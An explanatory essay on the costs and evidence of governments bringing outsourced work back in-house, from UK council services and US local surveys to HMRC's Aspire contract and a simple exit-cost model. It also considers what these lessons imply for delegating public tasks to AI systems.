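# Taking back outsourced government work, and what it implies for delegation to AI

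## What does it take to get a delegated government function back?

Outsourcing means paying an outside organisation to do work that public staff did or could do, such as collecting bins, running a prison or writing tax software. Insourcing brings such work back to public staff or a publicly owned company. Delegation means handing a task to a supplier or a machine while the government stays answerable for the result, so it includes both outsourcing and giving the task to an AI system. In privatisation, by contrast, the state sells an asset and the new owner charges for its use.

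Definitions of insourcing differ. *How to approach insourcing and outsourcing* (Lilly, Haddon and colleagues), a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, includes companies that the state owns jointly with a private firm. The UK government's *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* (2026), a guidance note for departments, defines insourcing more narrowly, as an organisation operating the service directly, usually with its own employees. A council that moves road repairs into a joint venture has insourced them under the first definition but not the second, so any count of insourced services depends on the definition used.

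### Why governments outsourced, and why some changed course

Britain, an early adopter, began large-scale outsourcing in the 1980s with council services such as waste collection. The Thatcher government forced councils to let private firms compete for the work, and later governments of both main parties extended the practice to prisons, hospitals and big IT projects. According to *Government outsourcing* (Sasse, Nickson and colleagues, 2020), public spending on procurement rose from £112 billion in 1987 to £292 billion three decades later, in 2019 prices. Those totals overstate the size of outsourcing because they include goods and building works.

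Governments first outsourced services mainly to save money. Ministers expected competition to push prices down, and in simple services it did. Sasse and colleagues found savings of up to 20% of operating costs when public bodies first contracted out cleaning, catering, maintenance and waste collection. The Economics Observatory puts the savings now at 5% to 10% at best. Savings fell partly because public bodies became more efficient themselves. Many of the original savings came from worse pay and conditions for staff, so a government that later takes the staff back on public-sector terms loses those savings.

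Scarce skills mattered more in IT. Government departments were leaders in large-scale computing into the 1960s. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) describes how, from the 1980s, they handed their IT functions, and sometimes whole IT departments, to a small number of very large firms. The firms often knew far more about the technology than the departments did, and some public bodies saved significant sums. But the contracts were long and huge. HMRC's Aspire contract, signed in 2004, took up 84% of the tax agency's technology spending. The software under these contracts aged, and much of it became legacy software, which stays in use despite its age because an important service depends on it. Many tax, pension and benefit systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

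Limits on headcount can also lead government to outsource work, because a contractor's employees do not count as civil servants. In March 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions chose Capita, a large outsourcing firm, to run payroll, recruitment and other office services for about 250,000 civil servants in four departments, under a contract called Synergy. *Shared services* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office told MPs full insourcing would have needed more than 1,600 extra full-time staff. In *Department for Work and Pensions* (Western, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, a junior minister called the headcount controls "a key consideration". Headcount was not the only reason, since officials had also judged outsourcing the best value for money. But a cap that contributes to outsourcing will also make it harder to bring the work back later.

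The governments that wanted work back mostly had practical reasons. Some services had gone badly. The Ministry of Justice outsourced large parts of the probation service in 2015, and by June 2020 it had decided to take all of it back. Carillion, which held more than 400 public contracts, collapsed in 2018. In some markets, competition disappeared. The Scottish government awarded an eight-year contract for escorting prisoners in 2018 to the only bidder left after two experienced firms pulled out. Outsourcing also made services harder to change, since a contractor can charge for each change to the agreed specification. Lilly and colleagues write that these charges are often what makes a contract profitable.

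In June 2026 ministers went further and made the return of services an explicit aim. The UK government's *Ambition to end era of 'outsourcing by default'* announced a test that departments must apply before renewing most service contracts worth more than £1 million. Officials ask whether the service would suit public delivery, and then whether the department has, or could realistically get, the people and equipment to run it. If the service is suitable but the department is not ready, the government suggests considering a shorter contract while the department builds its own team. The guidance came out two weeks after the Cabinet Office's letter defending the Capita contract.

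### Three degrees of reversal

A government can get work back to three different degrees. The mildest is changing supplier, where the work stays outside government but another firm or AI model does it. The next is taking control in-house, where the state runs the service, software or AI model itself. The furthest, which applies only where a machine had taken over the task, is having public staff do it without the machine.

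A hypothetical benefits office pays a contractor to handle housing claims. The contractor's 200 caseworkers read each claimant's papers, work out what the household should receive, and enter the result in a program the contractor wrote.

If the office changes supplier, a new firm takes over the case files, trains its people in the rules and connects its own software to the payment system. The office needs only enough officials to write the tender and check the work, and no caseworkers of its own. If the office brings the work in-house, it needs managers, premises and a right to use the program. It would probably get the existing caseworkers, because people who spend more than half their working time on a service that changes hands often move with it, and British employment rules protect their existing terms. The reversal is complete once they have moved, since people under public management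 are then deciding the claims.

A government can take back part of a function. Staffordshire council replaced a road maintenance contract with a joint venture in 2010, keeping the same firm as its partner. An official told Sasse and colleagues that the council's share of the work rose from 10% to 40%.

Now suppose the office had replaced the contractor with an AI system that reads the papers and proposes a decision for one official to approve. To change supplier, the office would switch to another company's model. That might take little more than a new contract and a new connection, but the new model will make different mistakes, so the office would have to test it on old claims before using it on live ones. To take control in-house, the office could install an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on its own computers. This would require engineers and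 hardware, but no caseworkers.

Returning the work to people is by far the biggest step here. The office would have to find perhaps 200 people who can decide housing claims, and no contractor employs them any more. An office can own and run its AI and still be no closer to deciding claims without it.

### What a return costs

The cost of return is everything a government spends or loses to reverse a delegation. For the benefits office, it would have six parts.

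- Exit payments go to the outgoing supplier, for instance a fee for ending the contract early.
- Assets and software rights include computers, licences, data and permission to run and alter the contractor's program. The UK government tells departments to establish early whether they or the supplier own these things.
- Recruitment covers caseworkers and, more awkwardly, experienced managers and specialists. The public sector may have to pay these people above its usual rates.
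- Double running means paying for the old service and the new one at once, until the new one is reliable. If the contract costs £12 million a year (an invented figure) and the two overlap for three months, the office pays £3 million extra.
- Errors during the handover are the late payments, lost files and wrong sums that claimants meet while the work changes hands.
- Delayed reforms are the improvements that the office puts off because its managers and programmers are busy with the move.

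Handover errors can be serious even when the work does not return to the state. Capita took over the administration of civil service pensions in December 2025. In *Administration of the Civil Service Pensions Scheme*, a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the Cabinet Office's most senior official acknowledged problems before and after the handover and called the service that members had received "unacceptable" (Little, 2026).

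Exit payments, purchases, recruitment and double running all produce invoices or payslips, so a finance team can budget for them if it has read the contract closely enough to know they are coming. The cost of errors is only partly recorded. The accounts will eventually include the overtime that clears a backlog, or a recovery taskforce like the one the Cabinet Office set up for pensions, but not the loss to a tenant who falls behind on rent because a payment came late. A delayed reform does not appear at all, because the loss is a benefit that nobody received. The hours that senior officials spend on the move are nearly as hard to see, because the government would have paid their salaries anyway. The published cost of a reversal is therefore closer to a minimum than to the full cost.

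Some published figures overstate the cost of getting work back because they include the cost of doing it afterwards. One council told Sasse and colleagues that taking waste collection fully in-house would have cost an extra £800,000 a year. About £500,000 of that was pension contributions. The other £300,000 was overtime, because council contracts were for 36 hours a week and the contractor's were for 40. The council set up its own trading company instead, which did not have to offer the full pension. Strictly speaking, the whole £800,000 was a yearly cost of employing the bin collectors on council terms, not a cost of taking the service back.

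Even the cost of continuing to outsource can be hard to establish. Capita valued the Synergy contract at £370 million over ten years, excluding any later changes and expansion. According to Markson, the government valued the first seven years at £606.6 million in its award notice.

Taking a service back requires time as well as money. Sasse and colleagues recommend that public bodies start planning at least two years ahead, and that they run a pilot first if the service is national or particularly complex. A department that starts with six months left on the contract will in practice have to extend it or find another supplier.

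### How dependence builds up

A few of these costs are fixed when both sides sign the contract, but others grow while it runs. Economists and public administration scholars have names for the ways this growth happens.

Asset specificity is how much more equipment, code or skill is worth in one relationship than anywhere else. Unlike a van, which any customer can use, a program that encodes one country's housing benefit rules is worth a great deal to the benefits office and almost nothing to anyone else, so the office cannot buy a ready-made substitute.

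Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier or system costs so much that the customer stays even when a better or cheaper one is available. Specific assets are one cause. Lilly and colleagues point to another, a market with so few suppliers left that they can raise the price.

Hold-up occurs when a supplier uses the customer's dependence to win better terms after the contract is in force. Suppose Parliament changes the housing benefit rules, and the contractor quotes three times what the change will cost it to make, knowing that no other firm understands the program. The price is hold-up to the extent that it reflects the office's lack of an alternative. Charging for the change is not hold-up in itself, since changes cost money to make.

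Hollowing out is the loss of the staff and knowledge that a government needs to do, judge or buy a piece of work. Margetts and Dunleavy found that IT outsourcing often left agencies unable to develop systems themselves or even to act as an "intelligent customer". The lost knowledge can be mundane. One council discovered only after insourcing its cleaning that the cleaners had been pushing a broken hoover around for two hours every morning, because the contract required vacuuming and did not mention repairs. A related term, organisational forgetting, means the decline of an organisation's skill when it stops practising a task or loses the people who did it.

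Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams have not fully written down, or could not. An experienced caseworker may sense that a tenancy agreement looks wrong before they can say why. By the time a government wants the work back, the supplier has much of this knowledge. A supplier that has just lost the contract has little reason to share it, apart from protecting its reputation with future customers.

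The usual way to keep this option open is to retain capability, meaning the staff, skills and tools a government needs to supervise, replace or take over delegated work. This costs money in years when nobody seems to need it, but it gives the government more options later. In 2021, the tax agency HMRC and two other departments chose to insource their shared office services because HMRC already had a working in-house operation.

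These ideas come from contracts with firms whose work is done by people, but governments are now delegating to AI as well, while still dependent on their older contractors. Margetts and Dunleavy describe the US, British and Australian governments as relying on both the big IT contractors and the Silicon Valley firms that supply cloud computing and AI. A few withdrawals have already taken place, including the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

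Some obstacles to taking a function back look likely to be smaller with AI. An AI supplier has no caseworkers whose pensions the state must take on, and a general-purpose model that can read a tenancy agreement for one office can read it for another, so it may be less specific to one office than a custom-built program. Hollowing out looks harder to avoid, because it depends on what the office's own staff have stopped doing.

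## How often do governments take work back, and does it save money?

The best records of governments taking back outsourced work come from local government, because thousands of municipalities provide much the same services and each can decide differently. The longest series comes from the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, which has surveyed US local governments every five years since 1982 about how they deliver some 65 to 70 services. For the 2007 edition, *Profile in Local Government Service Delivery Choices*, ICMA wrote to the chief administrators of 6,095 municipalities and counties, and 1,599 replied.

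The surveys did not measure returns directly, so the public administration scholars Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared the answers of governments that responded to two consecutive surveys. They counted a service as returned if a municipality contracted it out in the first survey and provided it in-house in the second, and as newly outsourced if the change went the other way.

| Period | Services that came back | Services newly contracted out |
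|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 18% |
| 1997–2002 | 18% | 12% |
| 2002–2007 | 12% | roughly equal to returns |
| Since 2007 | 10–11% | similar to returns |

These are shares of all services, including those that public staff provided throughout. Another 27% of services stayed with contractors from 1997 to 2002. So by 2002, governments had taken back about two in five of the services that were outsourced in 1997. *Insourcing and outsourcing* (Warner and Hefetz, 2012) describes a rough balance between returns and new contracts in the next period, and *Re-municipalization of public services* (Clifton, Warner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the balance has lasted.

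The two-in-five figure is probably too high. When ICMA later asked managers directly, only 14% of 2,296 local governments reported having brought a contracted service back in-house, down from 18% in 2012 (Warner and Aldag 2018, *Results of ICMA’s 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey*). That is far lower than the matched surveys imply. Each government provides dozens of services, so if a tenth of all services had come back, most governments should have had at least one return to report. Some of the apparent returns in the matched surveys may be two officials, five years apart, describing the same arrangement differently. Others may be withdrawals from a deal with a neighbouring council, which a manager might not think of as ending a contract. On either measure, returns are a normal part of local government and have not become more common.

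Managers mostly explained these decisions in practical terms. Of the 329 who gave reasons in 2017, 54% cited poor service quality and 46% cited insufficient savings. About a third said their own government had become more efficient, while 21% cited strong political support, 13% a lack of competing bidders and 12% trouble monitoring the contract. Statistical work supports this account, although managers may prefer to present a political decision as a managerial one. Clifton and colleagues describe an analysis of the 2017 survey in which political interests, unionisation and financial stress did not predict which governments took services back. Larger and professionally managed governments did so more often.

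### Returns in Europe

European researchers call the return of a local service to public control "remunicipalisation". Albalate, Bel and Reeves, in *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, found 1,052 cases since 2000 in an international database, including 257 in Germany, 168 in France, 117 in Spain and 105 in the United Kingdom. The yearly number rose after the financial crisis to 105 in 2016, then fell to 8 in 2023, though late reporting may explain part of the fall. The database includes only the cases somebody noticed, and Clifton and colleagues point out that more searching finds more cases. It also doesn't count the contracts that stayed outsourced, so nobody can use it to calculate the rate at which governments take services back.

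Researchers who have followed a fixed set of services have found that governments move work both outward and inward. *Shifting modes of service delivery in Dutch local government* (Gradus, Schoute and Budding, 2021) tracked 12 services between 2010 and 2018. How they were delivered changed in about 41% of observations. Of those changes, 54% moved work outward, to private firms, municipal companies or joint arrangements with other councils, and 46% moved it inward.

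Many English councils say they are taking services back in-house, but their spending has shifted only slightly. Sasse and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 73% of council officers and members said their council had insourced a service or was doing so. Respondents could answer yes even if their council had taken back only one small cleaning contract. The share of waste collection spending that went to outside firms fell only from 46% in 2011/12 to 42% in 2018/19, and the in-house share of adult social care spending stayed just under a quarter.

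### Which services come back

Governments take back waste collection, cleaning and catering fairly readily. From 2012/13 to 2018/19, 22 English councils insourced waste collection and 19 outsourced it. In the Dutch municipalities, most changes to internal services such as catering, finance and IT were returns in-house or moves to joint arrangements.

Asset specificity explains some of this. A council that wants its waste service back can buy or lease ordinary bin lorries and take on the crews. Gradus and colleagues found that services with highly specific assets were less likely to change hands at all.

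Asset specificity seems to obstruct a return mainly when the supplier owns the asset. Water and energy account for 541 of the 1,052 returns that Albalate and colleagues counted, even though a town's water pipes are about as specific as assets get. Part of the reason is that private firms were running many of these services. France, with 116 of the water cases, has a long history of private water management. French municipalities also usually keep ownership of the pipes while the firm operates them, so a town does not have to buy a network when the contract ends.

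Ease of measurement is a weaker guide to which services come back. A council can count missed bins, so it can tell whether a contractor is failing and whether its own crews do better. Gradus and colleagues found that services whose quality is hard to measure were less likely to come back, but also more likely to move outside the council, which is odd if difficulty of measurement makes contracts risky. Another Dutch study, *Municipalities’ Choices of Service Delivery Modes*, found that councils were less likely to contract out hard-to-measure services to begin with. The two results may be compatible, since a service that starts in-house can only move outward.

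Neither property explains why councils leave social care outsourced. A care home can serve any council's residents, but Hackney council in London left adult social care outsourced, although it took back waste collection, street cleaning, housing benefit administration and IT support. Several councils, including Hackney, told Sasse and colleagues that bringing social care in-house was too risky because the work is complex, its cost is rising, and some care must by law be independent of the council.

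The case for taking IT back in-house depends on the kind of IT work. Clifton and colleagues describe US municipalities that contracted out much of their IT in the 1990s and brought it in-house once they had the skills. Minneapolis took over its help desks and desktop support, which had been the contractor's most profitable work, and an official told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that the city would save nearly $3 million a year. Help desks are similar to cleaning in that the skills are common and many employers use the same equipment. This is less true of a system written for one agency.

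### The returns that nobody attempts

All of these figures describe returns that governments chose to make, so they include few of the hardest reversals. Councils outsource services that depend on specialized assets less often, and move them less often once outsourced. Sometimes they decide not to try, as Hackney did with social care.

Suppose a council has ten outsourced services, and taking them back would cost £1 million for the cheapest, £2 million for the next, and so on up to £10 million. If the council takes back only the four cheapest, a researcher who studies those cases will find an average cost of £2.5 million, although the average for all ten is £5.5 million. If the council used the researcher's figure to budget for taking back the tenth service, it would be £7.5 million short.

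The savings also depend on which services governments take back. They are most likely to take back those that contractors were running badly or overcharging for. An in-house team can easily improve on a failing contract, so its results are a poor guide to what would happen if a government took back a service that a contractor was running well.

### Does taking work back save money?

Sasse and colleagues looked for rigorous comparisons of cost and quality before and after insourcing and found none. They also found no study that robustly checked whether projected savings were achieved. Councils did have plenty of estimates, such as Islington council in London, which reported net savings of £14 million, or 3.5%, from insourcing £400 million of services since 2010. The best-supported example was the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency. Institute for Government researchers had checked its accounts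 and found that net operating spending fell 19% in two years as the agency brought its IT in-house.

The gap in the evidence has ordinary causes. Services often change in scope when they change hands, so the costs before and after are for different work. Once a service is in-house, its costs are spread across several departments and staff who work on it a few hours a week. Some officials also suspected that the estimates left out pension and insurance costs that rise over time. Warner and Aldag report that the share of American governments evaluating their private contracts fell from 47% in 2002 to 25% in 2017. A government that has not evaluated the contract has no baseline for judging its own performance after taking the work back.

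The evidence on quality is somewhat better, though it comes from single councils. Hackney's average wait for a housing benefit decision fell from 117 days under its contractor to 13 days in 2017/18, after the council had taken the work back. One council's road crews repaired 55% more pothole area per hour worked, a measure the previous contractor had also used. Some councils took work back even though they expected to pay more, because outsourcing was saving them only 1% or 2% and they wanted better quality or more control.

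European studies of cost are few and cover utilities. Albalate and colleagues describe three:

- In German cities, energy companies were no less productive after returning to public control.
- In France, water prices after a return did not differ systematically from prices in towns that had changed nothing.
- In Spain, water prices rose less after returns than after privatisations, but a few privatisations that started from abnormally low prices produced the whole difference.

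On this evidence, returning a utility to public control does not usually make it less efficient or more expensive for customers. But the studies largely do not measure the cost of the return. Customers' prices can stay level while the town pays from its general budget for legal fees, recruitment and running the old and new operations side by side.

The US Defense Department tried insourcing on a much larger scale. In April 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, announced that the department would cut support contractors from 39% of its workforce to the pre-2001 level of 26%, and would hire up to 30,000 civil servants over five years to replace them. In August 2010 he stopped the creation of most of these new posts, saying that the hoped-for savings had not appeared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, later criticised the department's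 method of comparing staff and contractor costs for giving officials too little guidance on overhead and training. A contractor's price normally includes its offices, managers and training, so comparing it with only a civil servant's pay and benefits will make the civil servant look cheap. The department could not reliably estimate the drive's savings at the start or measure them at the end.

### When insourcing is likely to work

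Sasse and colleagues lacked cost data, so they based their advice on interviews and past contracts. They identify four circumstances in which a public body should seriously consider taking a service back.

The case for doing work in-house is stronger when few suppliers compete for it. In 2018, 23% of UK public contracts went to the only bidder, up from 15% two years earlier, and a sole bidder has little reason to offer a low price. The case is also stronger when a service will need frequent changes. When the Home Office signed contracts for asylum accommodation in 2012, it forecast 20,000 to 25,000 people a year. By 2016 the three suppliers were housing more than 38,000, many in poor and unsafe conditions, and Serco said it had lost more than £100 million. An in-house service would have faced the same surge, but ministers could have changed its budget and standards without renegotiating a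 contract.

Insourcing can also help when separate contractors make work for one another. In one council, whenever the waste contractor missed a collection, the street cleaning contractor had more to clear up and passed the extra cost to the council. The council then took over both services, ran them as one, and removed a layer of managers.

The last of the four circumstances is when a public body lacks the commercial skill to manage a contract. It is also the most debatable, because a council too weak to supervise a contractor may be too weak to run the service. Sasse and colleagues reply that building a team that can do the work is probably easier and cheaper than building one that can negotiate with large outsourcing firms. That is plausible for street cleaning, where the work is familiar and the staff can transfer, but much less so for specialised software, where the public body would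 compete with the same firms for engineers.

### Ending a contract without taking over the work

How much a government saves by ending a contract depends on what happens to the work. If public staff take it over, the government has insourced it and has to pay them. If another contractor takes it over, the government has only changed supplier, though the announcement may look like a reversal of outsourcing. If nobody does the work, the government saves money by providing less.

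The US Department of Homeland Security ended contracts in bulk in 2025, during a government-wide drive led by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The department estimated that the terminations could avoid $10.5 billion in costs. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published in September 2026, traces about 95% of that sum to 30 IT contracts. These were ten-year framework contracts, which set terms for future orders without committing the department to buy much. In its estimate, the department counted the maximum it could have ordered under them.

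The department still needed the equipment and services. In the 2025 fiscal year alone, it committed more than $1.7 billion to meet the same needs through other government-wide contracts. Further orders through 2034 will reduce the saving again, by an amount that GAO could not estimate. A department spokesperson quoted by Columbia Gorge News defended its wider cost-cutting and put savings across the department at more than $13.2 billion, but that total does not address GAO's objection about the IT contracts.

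GAO separately examined 438 contracts that the department had ended in whole or in part, excluding frameworks of this kind. The department had committed about $1.67 billion to these contracts before ending them. By March 2026 it had withdrawn $249 million of commitments and added $157 million for supplier settlements and work that continued under partly ended contracts, a net reduction of $92 million.

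One of the 438 contracts paid for staff to process migrants at Del Rio, Texas. Customs and Border Protection ended it because the temporary facility there was closing and fewer people were arriving. The agency did not need anyone to take over the work. It had committed over $194 million to the contract by then and recovered about $211,000. Most of the money was for work that had already been done or still had to be paid for.

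The government-wide totals have the same weakness. By July 2026 DOGE was reporting savings of $110 billion from ended contracts, grants and leases, but GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) identifies some of the underlying estimates as incorrect or unsupported. A cancelled contract's value is an upper limit on the saving. The actual saving is that value minus what the government had already spent, what it would never have ordered and what it now pays someone else for the same work.

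### Britain's new test, and the case for leaving contracts alone

British departments must now apply the Public Interest Test before renewing most service contracts worth more than £1 million. The test covers the work itself as well as the contract. The UK government also told central departments that spend over £100 million a year on contracts to draw up five-year plans for rebuilding their in-house capacity.

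The first candidates are building management services, including cleaning and security, in 83 government buildings. If these services pass the test, the Cabinet Office hopes to start taking them back when the current contracts end in 2028. Training has moved sooner, with ministers abandoning the purchase of a new outside training framework in favour of a National School of Government and Public Services. The municipal record suggests that all of these services will return fairly easily.

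It is less clear whether the test covers IT. Ministers did not mention IT in the announcement, and Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes guidelines to ‘end era of outsourcing’* (2026) raised the question the next day. A £1 million threshold would cover most large IT contracts if it applied to them.

A test like this can also justify keeping a contractor. Sasse and colleagues found that outsourcing tends to work where suppliers compete, the buyer can measure what they add, and the service is not central to the purpose of government. Private prisons brought in new practices and raised performance across the prison system. Private treatment centres let the health service pay less for extra routine operations such as hip replacements. Outsourced probation in England and Wales met few of these conditions.

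When taking work back, a public body can give too little weight to a contract that is working, as happened in Nottingham. A private company, Circle, had run the city's NHS treatment centre for more than a decade, and the official inspector rated the centre "good". In 2019, after a long legal fight with Circle, local health commissioners transferred the centre to a hospital trust that was reportedly underprepared to run it.

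Bringing a service back in-house costs money even when the move goes smoothly. Suppose a service costs £10 million a year and public staff could run it for 2% less. The government would save £200,000 a year, so if the move costs £1 million, it would take five years to break even. Any serious failure during the handover would make that longer. Where a contract is cheap and reliable, and other firms would bid for it, the money may do more good elsewhere.

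Even a good contract can go bad later, when the government has forgotten how to do the work. Warner and Hefetz found that some US municipalities guard against this by splitting a service between public staff and contractors. The public team gives the city a price to compare with the contractor's, and it can take on more of the work if the contractor fails.

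## Why does leaving a supplier cost so much?

When a government first puts a service out to tender, it can usually choose among several firms. A few years into the contract, one firm knows how the service runs and the others would need months or years to learn it. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". A market with many bidders becomes a relationship between two parties who would both lose by ending it.

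The supplier also comes to depend on the customer. A firm that has written one country's tax software cannot sell it to another, and it has hired and trained people just for that work. A customer can use this to demand discounts when its budget is tight. But a large supplier can survive losing a customer, while a tax agency has to keep collecting tax as a new supplier learns the job. The supplier therefore usually has more bargaining power, which makes hold-up possible.

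Suppliers know all this when they bid. Mark Dearnley, then head of IT at the tax agency HMRC, told the Public Accounts Committee that most outsourcing contracts of the previous ten years had lost money for the supplier at first and made it back later (*Managing and Replacing the Aspire Contract*, 2016). The customer may pay no more in total under such a contract, but a supplier waiting for its profitable years has little reason to agree to changes. The low early price is also the one officials see when they decide whether to outsource.

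### One price for hiring, another for leaving

A small model shows how much a supplier can raise its price when taking the work back in-house is costly. Its logic comes from "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty", a 1989 paper in which the economist Avinash Dixit worked out when firms should enter or leave a market.

Suppose doing the work in-house costs *c* a year and a supplier charges *p* a year. Outsourcing has a one-off cost, *K1*, for the tender and the handover. Bringing the work back has a one-off cost, *K2*, including exit payments and the cost of errors. If the interest rate is *r*, a one-off cost of *K* equals paying *rK* every year forever.

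Outsourcing is worthwhile only if the yearly saving, *c − p*, is more than *rK1*. Once the work is outside, taking it back is worthwhile only if the yearly excess, *p − c*, is more than *rK2*. That gives two limits:

- Outsource if *p* is below *c − rK1*.
- Return if *p* is above *c + rK2*.

At any price in between, the government does best to leave the work where it is.

In an invented example, doing the work in-house costs £100 million a year, outsourcing it has a one-off cost of £40 million, and bringing it back has a one-off cost of £200 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the interest on those one-off costs is £2 million and £10 million a year. The government will therefore hire the supplier at any price below £98 million a year, and the supplier can later charge up to £110 million before leaving would save money. At £105 million, a government that had already outsourced the work would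 stay with the supplier, even though one that still did the work itself would not outsource it. If the cost of return grows to £400 million, the limit rises to £120 million.

So every extra £100 million in the cost of return is worth up to £5 million a year to the supplier. That gives the supplier a motive to keep hold of code, documents and experienced staff. A government should therefore be willing to pay something at the outset for contract terms that keep the cost of return low, for AI as much as for older software.

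The £110 million limit assumes that the savings from taking the work back would last forever. If the government expects the system to last only ten more years, it has to recover the £200 million in that time. This takes about £26 million a year at 5% interest, which raises the limit to £126 million. A minister who counted only the next four years of savings would accept a price of up to £156 million, so incumbent suppliers can charge more when politicians plan over short periods.

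Dixit was mainly interested in uncertainty, which pushes the two limits further apart. If a government takes the work back and the supplier's price then falls, it has spent £200 million for nothing. It may therefore wait even when the price is slightly above the upper limit, in case the price falls.

Suppliers often charge less than the upper limit. The contract may fix prices, and a firm that wants other government work has a reputation to protect. Rival suppliers also lower the limit. If another firm would do the work for £95 million and moving to it would cost £120 million, the incumbent can charge only £101 million before the customer leaves. Even a government that could never do the work itself therefore gains from being able to change supplier. With a large, old IT system, though, changing supplier can cost nearly as much as taking the work in-house, because the new firm needs the same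 code, data and knowledge that the government would.

### How HMRC came to depend on Capgemini

The Aspire contract began with a successful change of supplier, in which competition before signing cut expected costs. HMRC's predecessor, the Inland Revenue, had outsourced its IT to the American firm EDS for ten years. In 2004 it hired Capgemini, a French company, with Fujitsu and Accenture as the main subcontractors. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reports in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) that the switch cut expected costs by £1.6 billion compared with keeping the old contract.

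The tax agency had judged Capgemini's bid on an expected cost of £4.1 billion. By 2014 the auditors expected the agency's spending to reach £10.4 billion by June 2017, when the contract was due to end. Of the extra £6.3 billion, £1 billion came from merging the Inland Revenue's IT with that of the customs service, £3 billion from new projects and a wider scope, and £2.3 billion from a three-year extension.

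HMRC got more work and a longer contract for that money, so the overrun alone is not evidence of hold-up. The prices are stronger evidence. After 2004 HMRC did not put any significant part of the contract to the market, although comparisons with other customers had shown that it was paying above market rates. It used those comparisons to negotiate savings, which it estimated at £750 million by March 2014. The suppliers made £1.2 billion in profit, or 16% of what HMRC had paid. This was more than double the profit modelled in 2004, largely because there was more work. HMRC believed that the margin was normal for the industry, but the auditors noted that the contract was too large and broad to compare easily with others.

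HMRC also made it easier for its suppliers to exploit its dependence on them. In a 2007 renegotiation that brought savings, it extended the contract to 2017 and gave up its right to withdraw services. In 2009 it obtained more savings, but granted Capgemini and the subcontractors exclusivity, promised a minimum level of spending and suspended until 2011 its option to compare prices. It also weakened its right to a share of the suppliers' profits. The National Audit Office concluded that pressure to find savings had led HMRC to trade away bargaining power. In the model's terms, HMRC accepted a higher cost of leaving in return for a few years of lower prices.

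Foster (2015) reports in *Major projects in focus* that one of these concessions, Fujitsu's exclusive right to provide data centres, stayed in force even after HMRC had recognised that cloud storage made it poor value. HMRC won back some of its rights from 2012 onwards.

Capgemini had done the work well. Between 2007-08 and 2013-14, the time the average HMRC employee lost to IT breakdowns fell from about 46 hours a year to six and a half. The agency collected around £500 billion of tax a year with few serious failures. HMRC wanted to leave because the systems were expensive and ageing, and because the Cabinet Office had turned against long contracts with a single main supplier. The good service made the decision harder in one way, because any visible breakdown during the handover would compare badly with the years before it.

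### How the exit plan shrank

HMRC's first step was to take over direct management of the subcontractors Fujitsu and Accenture. Capgemini made a non-binding agreement to allow this in January 2012. The two sides then took three years to complete the change, which covered about £250 million of work a year.

HMRC's first full plan, in November 2014, was an ambitious one to leave Aspire completely by June 2017, take on up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff in stages, and put the remaining services out to tender. In December 2014, Capgemini accepted the outline of a full exit, again without a binding agreement.

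Another department's decision then affected the negotiation. The Cabinet Office had announced in January 2014 that government would not extend big IT contracts without a compelling case. In February 2015 the Department for Work and Pensions extended its hosting contract with Hewlett-Packard by three years. According to the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), Capgemini took this and other planned extensions to mean that the government had changed its position. Capgemini argued that its own deal was no longer balanced and demanded extensions for some services as a condition of releasing others early.

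Capgemini could make that demand because HMRC needed its consent to take anything back before June 2017. HMRC's alternative was to wait for the contract to end and move everything at once, the outcome it most wanted to avoid.

The plan went through three versions in a year. Net benefit here means the expected savings minus the costs, both converted to present-day values.

| Business case | Services extended | Supplier staff to bring in-house | Programme cost | Net benefit |
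|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | None | 3,100 | £563m | £372m |
| May 2015 | Three, for one to three years | 3,100 | £557m | £492m, later recalculated as £565m |
| November 2015 | Six, for three years | Undecided, but far fewer | £654m–£694m | £233m–£374m |

The expected net benefit of the third version was between £191 million and £332 million lower than that of the second. Most of the drop came from the profit margins and overheads that HMRC would keep paying on the services it left with suppliers. The gap would narrow with time. HMRC calculated that by 2020-21 the plan it chose would cost only about 10% more a year to run than the May version.

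It is hard to say how much of that loss was due to hold-up. The auditors wrote that other public bodies' deals had strengthened Capgemini's negotiating position. Dearnley told MPs that HMRC had not known about the other department's extension, but that this made no difference to the outcome because a full exit by June 2017 would have been too risky. He was defending his own plan, but he had a point. In July 2015 ministers approved only the first stage of insourcing and asked for different options for the rest. That autumn, HMRC promised the Treasury £717 million a year in savings and around £1 billion in extra tax by 2020-21, and both depended on the IT systems continuing to work. Those commitments would have been a reason to leave more slowly even if Capgemini had cooperated fully.

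In August 2015, Capgemini won another concession from HMRC, a single agreement on all the remaining transfers. HMRC had meant to negotiate them one group of services at a time, but Capgemini argued that this was unsettling its staff and causing them to leave. Its staff may well have been unsettled, but a single agreement also gave HMRC less chance to learn from one transfer before it bargained over the next.

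Liam Maxwell, the government's former chief technology officer, was unsurprised that a supplier had used one department's extension as an argument against another. "Of course they are going to do that," he told the committee. The Cabinet Office was then reviewing about 30 cases a month across government, including this extension, and did not keep departments updated on them. Suppliers that worked for several departments could follow these decisions themselves, but HMRC, which was negotiating the largest IT contract in government, learned of the extension only afterwards.

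### The bill for leaving Aspire

HMRC set aside up to £700 million to replace Aspire between 2014-15 and 2021-22. The budget covered buying back assets, staff, consultants and lawyers. About a quarter of it was an allowance for the fact that such estimates are usually too low. Another £100 million was for moving data off the suppliers' servers, and HMRC would need that money only if a separate cloud programme failed. In return, HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020-21, roughly three quarters of it from cutting suppliers' margins and overheads.

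At the full rate, the savings would cover the budget in three and a half years. Under the model, HMRC should have left long before it did, because interest on £700 million at 5% is £35 million a year, far less than the £200 million a year in savings.

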